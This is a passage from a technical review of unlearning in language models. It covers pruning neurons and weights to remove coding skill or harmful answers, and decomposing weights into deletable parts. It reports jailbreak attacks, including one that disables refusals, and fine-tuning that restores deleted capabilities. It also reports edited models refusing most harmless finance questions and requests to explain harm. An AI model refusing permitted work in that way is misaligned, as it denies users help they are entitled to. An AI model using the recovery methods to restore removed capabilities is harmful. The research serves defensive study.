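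Zero is a poor replacement value for some neurons. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head's output can disturb layer normalization more than replacing it with an average or with its output on other text. In one case, this disturbance raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been contributing to it. But a better constant may not be enough. Pochinkov and Schoots tried compensating for deleted attention neurons by adding their average contribution on retained text, and in early tests this did not work well. Neuron Adjust uses a replacement that depends on the input, so a neuron that serves two skills can keep serving one of them.

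Li, Sun and Weng made Llama-3-8B forget each of seven languages in turn. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but using it to forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed at least one other language, which shows the limits of treating neurons one by one. Key Space Detection spared the remaining languages better because it intervenes only when the whole pattern of activations matches.

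Both methods achieve this precision by leaving the skill in the original weights, so anyone who has those weights can run the model without the adjustment or the check. Key Space Detection is in effect a filter that recognizes certain questions, and the tests do not show how well it recognizes the same questions when they are reworded. One of the tests, MBPP+, checks the programs with 35 times as many test cases, which makes the grading stricter but doesn't reword the request. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore still has to deal with a shared neuron inside the weights, for instance by deleting only those of its connections that serve code.

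## Deleting individual weights: code, harmful answers and facts

When two skills share a neuron, deleting individual weights could cut the connections that serve one skill and keep those that serve the other. Two studies from 2026 tried this on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. Kum and colleagues deleted the weights that matter most for code. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, deleted those that matter most for answering harmful requests, then tried the same with factual knowledge. The methods are similar, but the damage to other skills differed greatly between the three targets.

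### Estimating what each weight contributes

Selective pruning scores a neuron by its activations. A weight has no activation of its own, so both studies use gradients instead. Write L for the model's loss on some text, w for one weight, and g for the gradient of L with respect to w. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It takes the slope of the loss at the weight's current value and extends it in a straight line to where the weight is zero. If w is 0.5 and g on code is −0.2, the product w · g is −0.1, so deleting the weight should raise the loss on code by about 0.1, which means the weight helps the model predict code. If g were +0.2, deleting the weight should lower the loss by about 0.1. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the product for every weight, whereas measuring the effects directly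 would require deleting billions of weights one at a time.

The approximation estimates the effect of deleting each weight alone. Deleting many at once can do more damage than the sum of the estimates, or less if other parts of the network compensate. The scores therefore only identify candidates, and researchers have to delete the weights and measure the effect to find out whether they mattered.

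Kum and colleagues divide their texts into domains and score a weight by

I(w) = sum over domains of | w · (sum of g over the texts in the domain) |

They compute this score on code in ten programming languages and again on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages. Then they rank all the weights in the model's layers together and keep

R = top k of I(code), without the top k of I(Wikipedia)

where k is a share of the weights, such as 0.5%. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B hold about 7 billion weights, so the top 0.5% for code is about 35 million. About 24 million remained after the subtraction. Roughly a third of the weights that mattered most for code were thus also among those that mattered most for Wikipedia.

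The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so the two example weights above would both score 0.1, although one helps with code and the other hinders it. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer given the request, and they delete only weights whose average product w · g is strongly negative, because those weights help to produce the answer. To protect ordinary skills, they exclude from deletion the weights with the largest absolute products on ordinary instructions, since a strong influence in either direction is worth preserving. In their tests, this combination gave the best trade-off, while deleting weights with strongly positive products on the harmful answers made the models more harmful.

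The data sets are small. Orgad and colleagues used 412 harmful requests, answered by a copy of the model whose safeguards they had disabled, and 412 ordinary instructions. They chose the two cutoffs separately for each model using another 100 harmful requests, whereas Kum and colleagues used the same k for both rankings.

### Removing code

Kum and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks. HumanEval contains 164 short Python problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes its tests. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues an everyday description. The fourth benchmark is perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for k = 0.5%. The matched control has as many weights in each matrix as the region R, with the same distribution of sizes.

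| Model | Deletion | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| Mistral-7B | Code region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| Mistral-7B | Matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
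| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

All three models stopped solving the programming problems, while the controls kept most of their scores. Neither the number of deleted weights nor their size can explain the difference. The ten languages used to choose the weights did not include Python, so the deleted weights must support something that programming languages share.

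The control is weaker evidence that the region is specific to code. It matches the deleted weights in number but not in importance, and deleting unimportant weights would do little harm to any skill. A stricter control would delete the same number of weights that are equally important for something else, such as translation. Without it, the evidence for selectivity has to come from the other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B lost ten points but stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing. However, its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the subtraction was meant to protect, nearly doubled, while the control's rose by 14%.

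Kum and colleagues regard the model as still working because its HellaSwag score held up and its perplexity less than doubled. That rules out a general collapse, but the damage is similar to what Pochinkov and Schoots caused on general text when they deleted OPT-6.7B's code neurons. HellaSwag scores are also easier to maintain than HumanEval scores, because the model only has to rank four endings, while one wrong character can make a program fail. A HumanEval score of zero means that the model no longer writes working programs. It may still contain a good deal of programming knowledge, and none of the four benchmarks tests whether it can read or explain code.

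### Why the mathematics suffered

The largest side effect was on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.5% to 18.0% on GSM8K, while the control still scored 74.5%. The smallest deletion, with k = 0.1%, harmed the two skills almost equally, lowering the score for code by 54% and the score for mathematics by 50%. At k = 0.25% the deletion was more selective, leaving 3.7% on code and 47.5% on mathematics.

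One explanation is that writing a program and working through a word problem use some of the same weights. Both require the model to keep track of quantities and carry out steps in order. Training experiments also suggest this overlap. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes 3,331 fine-tuning runs in which disrupting the structure of the training code lowered performance mainly on code and mathematics. If models learn part of their mathematics from code, we should expect the two skills to share some weights.

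But the deletion doesn't show that coding and mathematics are inseparable, because Kum and colleagues protected only weights that matter for Wikipedia. A weight used for both code and mathematics, but not for encyclopedia articles, could still be deleted. Adding mathematics problems to the protected texts would test this directly. If the HumanEval score still fell to zero but the GSM8K score survived, the earlier loss of mathematical ability was due to a flaw in the retain data. If protecting mathematics also preserved the ability to code, the two skills depend on the same weights.

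Results from the other two models suggest that strong entanglement is less general. Mistral-7B lost 22 points on mathematics, compared with 15 for the control, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 13, compared with 5 for the control. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems, so gaps of 7 and 8 points from a single run could be due to chance. The effect in Llama-3.1-8B is far too large to be due to chance, and it recurred after Kum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on general instructions and extracted the region again. Mathematics then fell from 72.5% to 13.5%, compared with 63.0% for the control.

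The model could also have become less precise at writing long answers in general, which may have contributed. GSM8K and HumanEval both require long outputs in which an early mistake can spoil the result, while HellaSwag requires no writing. Testing the model on a long, exacting task without code or arithmetic would distinguish this explanation from the possibility that code and arithmetic share weights.

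### Using the same region after the model changes

Developers often alter a model before they deploy it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning for compression zeroes the weights that contribute least overall. If such changes moved the ability to code to different weights, a developer would have to locate it again in every version. Kum and colleagues therefore took the region found in one version of each model and deleted the same weights in seven altered versions: three quantized to 4 bits, three with 30% of their weights pruned, and one adapted with LoRA. For LoRA, the region came from a model that had started from the same weights and been fully fine-tuned on the same 500 general instructions.

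HumanEval scores fell to zero or nearly zero in all 21 cases. The LoRA version of Mistral-7B kept the most, a little under a tenth of its original score. In the matched controls, scores were between 61% and 115% of the original.

However, when Kum and colleagues extracted the region again from each altered model, they recovered only 22% to 73% of the original weights, with a median of about 60%. Sampling different texts explains little of this loss, since repeating the extraction on an unchanged model with new samples recovered at least 92.7%.

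Deleting the weights chosen both times did the most damage in 20 of the 21 cases, though it reduced the score to zero in only four. In the version of Llama-3.2-3B quantized with a method called GPTQ, deleting the 4.2 million shared weights cut the HumanEval score from 48.8% to 0.6%. Deleting the 6.1 million weights chosen only in the original model cut it to 18.9%, and deleting the 5.8 million chosen only after quantization cut it to 33.5%.

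A developer can therefore search once for the weights to delete and use the result for several compressed versions of a model. The finding does not show that a deleted capability stays deleted, because the changes came before the deletion and none was meant to teach the model to code. The changes were also mild. Kum and colleagues tried each form of compression at only one strength, and longer training might move the skill to other weights.

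### Removing harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues deleted about five in every million weights (0.0005%), far fewer than it took to remove code. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using attacks that get past a model's refusals. An automatic classifier, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific information useful to the person asking, so a willing but vague answer scores low. The table compares two of the models before and after the deletion.

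| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers under attack | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average of six reasoning and reading tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
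| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, and perplexity rose by 4% and 8%, compared with 84% when Llama-3.1-8B lost its ability to code. The last two rows show what the models still understand about harm. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the ability to produce harmful content is distinct from the ability to recognize and explain it. The figures broadly support this, since both models still recognized at least 90% of harmful requests. But Llama also judged 32% of harmless requests to be harmful, so its recognition was somewhat impaired.

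Part of the drop in harmfulness comes from refusals that the attack failed to prevent. In a separate test, Orgad and colleagues used a stronger attack that disables the refusal behaviour itself. Llama's harmfulness score was then 0.35 with the deletion and 0.67 without it, while Qwen2.5-14B's score with the deletion was 0.13. Other cutoffs worked better for Llama. The best setting in a sweep of many removed 96% of the harmfulness under the stronger attack and lowered the model's trivia accuracy by at most 10%, but a developer would have to search for such a setting.

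Deleting weights chosen for one type of harm also reduced other types. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using requests of one type, such as those about malware, and excluded any requests that also belonged to the type they would test. The edited models produced much less hate speech, adult content and content about physical harm. The weights chosen for different types of harm overlapped considerably more with one another than with the weights chosen for trivia.

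This is convenient for a developer who wants to stop all harmful answers, but a drawback for one who wants to remove a single dangerous subject and leave the rest of the model alone, because the weights found in this way are not specific to that subject. They seem to support a general step that turns what the model knows into a harmful answer. The tiny number of weights involved fits this explanation, since so few could hardly store the details of several unrelated subjects.

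### Separability grows with training

Harmful answers can be removed much more cleanly than code, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to alignment training. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and, in their view, also compresses the production of harmful content into fewer weights. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. At each stage, they looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than a given share.

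| Stage of training | Weaker attack, at most 10% loss | Stronger attack, at most 10% loss | Stronger attack, at most 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.0% | – | – |
| Continued pretraining | 22.2% | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.3% | – | – |
| Imitation of example conversations | 74.7% | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 96.3% | 36.6% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.7% | 29.3% | 95.6% |

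Under the weaker attack, separability rises through most of the sequence. The stronger attack disables refusals, and the reduction after imitation then shrinks to 29.2%, so the improvement from imitation depended largely on refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred answers, brought a deeper change, but it appears only once the permitted loss is slightly more than 10% of the model's accuracy. With a permitted loss of five percentage points, about 11% of these models' accuracy, the reductions at the last three stages are 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%.

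Comparisons between other models mostly agree. Under the weaker attack and with at most 10% lost, the best deletion removed 47.6% of the harmfulness from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 92.8% from its instruction-tuned version. Under the stronger attack, deletion reduced harmfulness by only 26.5% in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which had no explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, because deletion reduced its harmfulness by 93.5% before any instruction tuning. Orgad and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data included examples of refusals, since it already refused 48% of the harmful requests. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

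The results also depended on model size. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers could not be separated from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. They could be separated at 7 billion, but with substantial damage to other abilities, and were most separable at 14 and 32 billion. A failed deletion in a small model is therefore only weak evidence that deletion would fail in a larger one.

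### Factual knowledge resists the same method

To test whether the method could remove every ability this cleanly, Orgad and colleagues applied it to facts. They gave each of the three models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, computed the signed scores on the answers, and excluded the protected weights as before. As accuracy fell, the capacity for harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models. They conclude that facts cannot be separated the way harmful answers can, perhaps because recalling them uses weights that much of the model's language depends on.

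This result is harder to interpret because the skill to preserve was giving harmful answers. StrongREJECT rewards specific information, so a model that had lost its facts would score lower even if the step that produces harmful answers were untouched. A test of grammar, or of reasoning about a passage supplied in the prompt, would have made a better retain set. The target, general knowledge, was also very broad. Most unlearning aims to remove facts about one subject, which may be separable from the rest of a model even if general knowledge as a whole is not.

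Results for other targets varied by model. Orgad and colleagues could remove the ability to detect harmful requests from Qwen2.5-14B while leaving most other abilities in place, but in Llama-3.1-8B, detection, trivia and the coherence of the text declined together. The same deletion method can thus look precise or crude depending on the target and the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt found that the precision of gradient-based unlearning also depends on entanglement. A clean deletion of harmful answers therefore doesn't show that deletion is better than fine-tuning, which might do just as well on such a separable target.

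### Refusing too much

The most conspicuous collateral damage did not show up on standard benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues generated harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that the models had learned to refuse, such as insider trading. Before the deletion, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.3% of them and fully answered 86.4%. Afterwards it refused 70.1% and fully answered 12.1%, although its accuracy on trivia had dropped by only four points.

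The Qwen models were damaged less. They still answered about nine in ten questions at length. Neither had apologized before, but the 14-billion-parameter model now began 73.0% of its responses with an apology, and the 32-billion-parameter model began 45.9% that way.

The models also refused requests to explain harm. When Orgad and colleagues asked why a given request was harmful, without asking for help with it, refusals rose from 50% to 100% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B. The quality scores in the earlier table come from answers obtained by getting past these refusals, so the models could still explain harm, but an ordinary user could no longer get them to do so. A content moderator might want a model that can explain harm but cannot produce harmful answers, and would need to fix the refusals first.

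These failures resemble the drop that Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya measured after RMU on safe questions close to hazardous topics. Deletion and further training both damaged the subjects nearest to the target, and in both cases the damage hardly showed in scores on a general exam.

### What survives a deletion

If a skill disappears after a deletion but survives a matched control, the deleted weights were necessary for it, given the rest of the network. Other weights may be necessary too. Kum and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B by removing its smallest weights, and the compressed model scored 53.0% on HumanEval. The score fell to 13.4% when they deleted 18.4 million weights that only the first extraction had chosen, and to 6.1% when they instead deleted 14.9 million that only the second had chosen. The model needed both sets to code properly, even though they had no weights in common. Similarly,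 when Orgad and colleagues spared the top-ranked weights for harmful answers and deleted the next-ranked ones, harmfulness still fell.

Necessary weights are also not sufficient, since five weights in a million could not produce a sentence on their own. To show sufficiency, one would have to keep the chosen weights, remove the others and find the skill intact, or transplant the weights into a model that lacks it. The weights that harmful answers depend on are "compact" only in number, because they are spread through much of the model. When Orgad and colleagues deleted only the chosen weights within a limited range of layers, no range covering a quarter of Llama's layers reproduced the full effect, nor did any range covering half the layers in the Qwen models. In contrast, deleting the weights for refusal in just five to seven neighbouring layers removed it as thoroughly as deleting them everywhere.

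Showing that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Orgad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model on 30 harmful examples and then asking it to answer other harmful requests. Much of the lost ability returned. On five requests for which they published StrongREJECT scores, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.66 with the deletion and 0.73 without it. They chose these requests to illustrate differences in content, so the averages are only a rough guide. But 30 examples can hardly have taught the model the details needed for unrelated requests, so most of what came back must have survived in the remaining weights.

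The classifier may overstate the recovery, because some of the answers had the form of a harmful response but vague or useless content. Orgad and colleagues therefore had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, from 1 to 10. The models without the deletion had a median rating of 9 in all three cases, while those with it were rated lower overall and had more answers between 1 and 4. The deletion still offered some protection after 30 examples. Repeating the test with 300 or 3,000 examples would show whether the deletion only delays recovery.

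A related experiment suggests that deleting weights does little to stop a model from later learning bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. For each field, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, found the weights that supported its answers to another 1,000 prompts, and deleted those weights from the original model. Then they fine-tuned the edited model on the same 5,000 examples.

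The edited models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects much less often than unedited ones, and deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect. The edited models still learned to give bad advice within the field as well as unedited ones did, even on the 1,000 prompts used to choose the weights. The deleted weights had linked bad advice within the field to harmful answers on other subjects.

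It is unknown whether unlearning by fine-tuning would have withstood any of this better. Neither Kum and colleagues nor Orgad and colleagues compare their deletions with gradient-based unlearning. For harmful answers, the comparison would need little new work. Researchers could train a second copy of the model with a loss such as gradient difference until it loses as much accuracy on trivia as the copy with deleted weights, then give both copies the same 30 examples and count how many harmful requests each can answer.

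## Splitting weights into components that can be deleted

Neurons and weights are units of a network's design, and nothing in training forces a skill to fit into either. For example, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons. Each neuron helps compute several functions and each function uses several neurons, so deleting one neuron would damage several functions and might not fully remove any of them. When Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the functions spread over both layers.

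A single weight can also combine contributions from more than one function, and this may not be apparent from its size. Suppose one function contributes 0.5 to a weight and another contributes −0.4. The stored value is 0.1, which looks unimportant, but setting it to zero removes both contributions.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar spread in the attention layers of a small language model. In the second layer, one of the six heads attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would usually credit that head with the behaviour. But other heads also attend to recent tokens, so deleting only that head would have left part of the behaviour in place. Ablating a single read-and-write pair that runs through all six heads greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

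### A matrix as a sum of subcomponents

Parameter decomposition looks for components that can span neurons, heads and layers. In an example from Braun and colleagues, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons, but together they form one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

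Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder, Δ, to the sum of subcomponents introduced earlier:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent UVᵀ reads the direction V and writes the direction U, and Δ is the part of the weight matrix left after subtracting the subcomponents. The decomposition covered 24 matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each matrix of one type, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, was allotted 3,584 subcomponents, although 768 would have been enough to reproduce it exactly. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available across the model, about 10,000 ended up in use. A mechanism that spans several matrices requires several subcomponents, and a separate clustering step can group subcomponents that tend to be necessary at the same time.

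To choose among the possible decompositions, the method imposes four requirements:

- The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input.
- Ablating the unneeded subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent does something as simple as possible.

The words "in any combination" make the third requirement strict. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating either one alone changes it, so both count as needed. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that has a separate component for every training text and switches on only the matching one. Such a lookup table could reproduce every output without reflecting how the model works, but it fails when the other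 components are left on, because they interfere.

### Training the decomposition

A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs. It takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. Its dimensions suggest that it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The network is used only for analysis, so a developer no longer needs it after choosing what to delete.

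During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may be kept, weakened or removed. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, which discourages the decomposition from leaving useful computation there.

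The original model stays fixed while the subcomponents and the second network learn to minimize five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence when a search has chosen r to do the most damage |
| Importance | High values of g, so that few subcomponents count as needed |
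| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs very often |
| Remainder | Large entries in Δ |

The frequency loss discourages a single rank-one matrix from serving two unrelated purposes. Splitting such a matrix in two would not lower the importance loss, because one of the halves would still be needed each time. The frequency loss adds about n · log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully needed at n positions in a batch. One subcomponent needed at 8 positions adds 25.4, while two that are each needed at 4 positions add 18.6 together, so splitting lowers this loss.

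### From attributions to adversarial search

This design developed in three stages. Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) gave each component as many weights as the whole network, so it needed a lot of memory. For each input, it used gradients to estimate each component's importance, kept a preset number of the highest-ranked components and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. The results were sensitive to that number, and gradients can be poor estimates of the effects of ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one subcomponents, learned their importance and tested it with random partial ablations. APD and SPD were both demonstrated on toy networks. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method described above, added the adversarial search and the frequency loss, and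 was the first of the three to decompose a whole language model.

Random ablation can miss serious flaws because small errors cancel out. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift a word's logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Ablating a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, but ablating exactly those that push it up lowers it by 50. VPD searches for such combinations by using gradient ascent on r to increase the divergence, then trains the decomposition to withstand them. When Bushnaq and colleagues left this step out, a search could find ablations of "unneeded" subcomponents that made predictions worse than random guesses.

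### Decomposing only what matters for one subject

A developer who wants to remove one capability may not need to decompose everything else. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposes a method for this case that takes less compute. Running the decomposition only on text about the target doesn't work, because activations on a narrow set of texts vary in only some directions. The subcomponents can take arbitrary values in the other directions, so deleting them has unpredictable effects on other text.

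Targeted decomposition therefore trains on both target text and general text. The remainder Δ now serves as a catch-all component for everything that matters only on general text. On target text, the adversarial search can ablate the catch-all by any amount, so the subcomponents have to handle that text without it. On general text, the catch-all stays fully on and the method ablates only unneeded subcomponents, at random. The importance loss applies to both streams but not to the catch-all. A mechanism that serves only general text therefore adds the least loss when it is in the catch-all, and training pushes the remaining subcomponents to interfere with general text as little as possible.

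Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. They obtained 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, which produced 9,972. On CSS, the average divergence under adversarial ablation was 0.45.

The two streams resemble a forget set and a retain set, and the choice of target text matters here too. When the target was two short lines of Python, the method found 77 subcomponents, while the same lines use 1,708 in the full decomposition. This is partly because subcomponents that always act together on the target text can merge into one. If the target is too narrow, the method may therefore merge subcomponents that a developer would want to delete separately.

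### Why deleting components should be more precise

Braun and colleagues suggested that decomposition could make unlearning more precise because it describes a model in terms of the weights that an edit would change. The full argument rests on four premises:

1. A network uses only part of its machinery on any one input.
2. The decomposition finds the parts that the network really uses.
3. Ablating a subcomponent changes nothing on inputs that don't need it.
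4. Some subcomponents serve the unwanted capability and little else.

If all four hold, deleting those subcomponents harms the capability and spares the rest. Selective pruning also relies on finding specialized parts. Decomposition differs mainly in the third premise, free ablation, because it trains its parts to be deletable. Gradient-based unlearning has to protect other skills each time it removes something. A full decomposition does this work in advance, on general text, and a developer could reuse it for many targets.

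The evidence that networks use only some of their components at a time is fairly good. In the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues counted an average of 205 needed subcomponents per position, or 2.1% of those in use. But running the model on only these raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the subcomponents marked as unneeded did contribute something, at least collectively.

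It is less clear that the decomposition finds the parts the network uses. Repeating it from different random starting points gave noticeably different subcomponents. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write. Identical directions would score 1, and untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Even if they are right, two developers with the same target could delete different weights.

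One test also raises doubts about whether VPD scales to larger models, though it is not decisive. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied VPD to single matrices from three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and deleting the chosen subcomponents was no more selective than deleting random ones. However, the test measured changes at the matrix's own output, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions. It also used the same loss weights for VPD in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning them for each model.

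The losses also don't guarantee that any subcomponent is specific to a subject such as biology. The frequency loss favours specialized subcomponents, but the one that produces attention to recent tokens is needed on 96.7% of tokens. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents used for CSS are also used for other text, so a developer could not delete them all without affecting that text. Entanglement remains a problem too. In the two-skill matrix, deleting skill A's component changed the output on skill B's input, so B needed that component in the sense used here, and free ablation offers no protection in such a case.

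### How well free ablation holds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested free ablation by searching for the most damaging masks on 128 texts. The search could weaken or remove subcomponents only as far as the second network had marked them unneeded, and it had to apply the same choices to all the texts.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
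| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If free ablation held perfectly, every divergence in the table would be zero. Even 0.83 is substantial, since it means that the probabilities of the words the original model rated as likely have fallen, on a suitably weighted average, to less than half their original values. With random masks, the divergence was only about 0.24. The divergence of 40.2 after 320 steps is far higher than the 10.8 that a model could reach at most by giving all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The ablated model must by then be giving almost no probability to words that had a high probability in the original.

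Taken literally, the third premise is false for this decomposition. How much this matters for unlearning depends on which deletions a developer would make. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel. A search can stop them cancelling by removing only the mechanisms whose noise pushes in one direction, as in the logit example above. In their example, a developer erases knowledge of biology by deleting the subcomponents needed for it. Those deletions would be very unlikely to remove noise mostly in one direction on an unrelated text, so this kind of damage should be rare.

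A systematic flaw would be more serious, because an ordinary deletion could then harm many texts that have nothing to do with biology. The shared masks were meant to make the search find such flaws, and they make it harder to dismiss the large figures as noise on individual texts. But the search had tens of thousands of values to adjust, which may have been enough to fit peculiarities of those 128 texts. One could check by applying the worst masks to new texts, where the divergence would stay high if the flaw were systematic and fall sharply if the search had mostly fit noise.

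Deleting a subject would probably cause more damage than a random mask and less than an adversarial one. Subcomponents for biology, for example, are related to one another, so their errors may add up more than those of a random selection, but they aren't chosen to cause as much damage as possible. The figures of 0.24 and 40.2 are therefore rough best and worst cases. Finding where a real capability falls between them requires deleting it and measuring the effect on everything else.

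### What free ablation leaves open

Even perfect free ablation would only limit collateral damage on inputs where the model doesn't need a subcomponent. It would not ensure that deleting the subcomponent removes the capability on inputs where the model does use it.

One reason is that networks can have backups. If either of two mechanisms can produce an answer alone, the importance loss favours marking only one as needed. In targeted decomposition, the other can end up in the catch-all, so a developer who deletes the visible mechanism leaves the backup in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by ablating subcomponents one at a time, both in the full model and in a reduced model without the catch-all and the inactive subcomponents. If an ablation does clear damage in the reduced model but almost none in the full one, something outside the reduced model must be compensating.

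As a check, they built a toy network with two attention layers, each of which could copy a number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem for CSS, but not for the short Python lines in a larger, 12-layer model. Because the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, it can reveal hidden backups but can't rule them out.

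The losses also don't measure how well a deletion withstands retraining. They compare the original model with ablated versions whose remaining weights do not change, but an attacker who retrains the model changes those weights. If a developer removes sixteen subcomponents from a matrix, a LoRA addition with sixteen read-and-write pairs could reverse the change exactly. Training on a few examples might lead LoRA to that solution or to another that works as well, but this depends on the gradients in the edited model, which none of the five losses constrains.

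## What happens when decomposed components are deleted or edited

Researchers have deleted or rewritten chosen components to change what a model predicts or recalls, from a single closing bracket to everything it can recall about Harry Potter. The smallest targets gave the cleanest results. Few of these experiments included a model fine-tuned to make the same change for comparison.

### Two subcomponents and a closing bracket

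Bushnaq and colleagues examined how their 67-million-parameter model continues the text "< u , v". The model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. They traced which subcomponents contributed most to that prediction and deleted the top two, which belong to the output matrices of the last two feed-forward layers.

| Deleted | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The subcomponent in the last layer | 0.158 |
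| The subcomponent in the layer before it | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

Deleting the subcomponent in the last layer reduces the odds of the bracket to 16% of their original value, and deleting the other reduces them to 27%. If the two effects were independent, deleting both subcomponents would give the bracket a probability of 0.048. The measured probability is close to this, so neither subcomponent seems to compensate for the loss of the other.

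Some of the lost probability moved to other marks, such as a closing round bracket. The model no longer chose the right type of bracket but still tended to close something. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this apparently precise effect on one prompt, without a matched control. The result shows that the two subcomponents were necessary for this prediction, but not what else they do.

They also deleted the attention subcomponents involved in the same prediction, one layer at a time, with less tidy results. In the second layer, this cut the probability of ">" to 0.015 and made the end-of-document marker the most likely continuation. In the third, it cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 but raised the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. In the fourth, they spared one subcomponent, and the probability of ">" fell only to 0.498. Deleting that one ruined the prediction, probably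 because it sets the typical size of the activations. A subcomponent can thus be necessary for a capability without being specific to it, so a developer who deleted every necessary subcomponent would also remove general ones.

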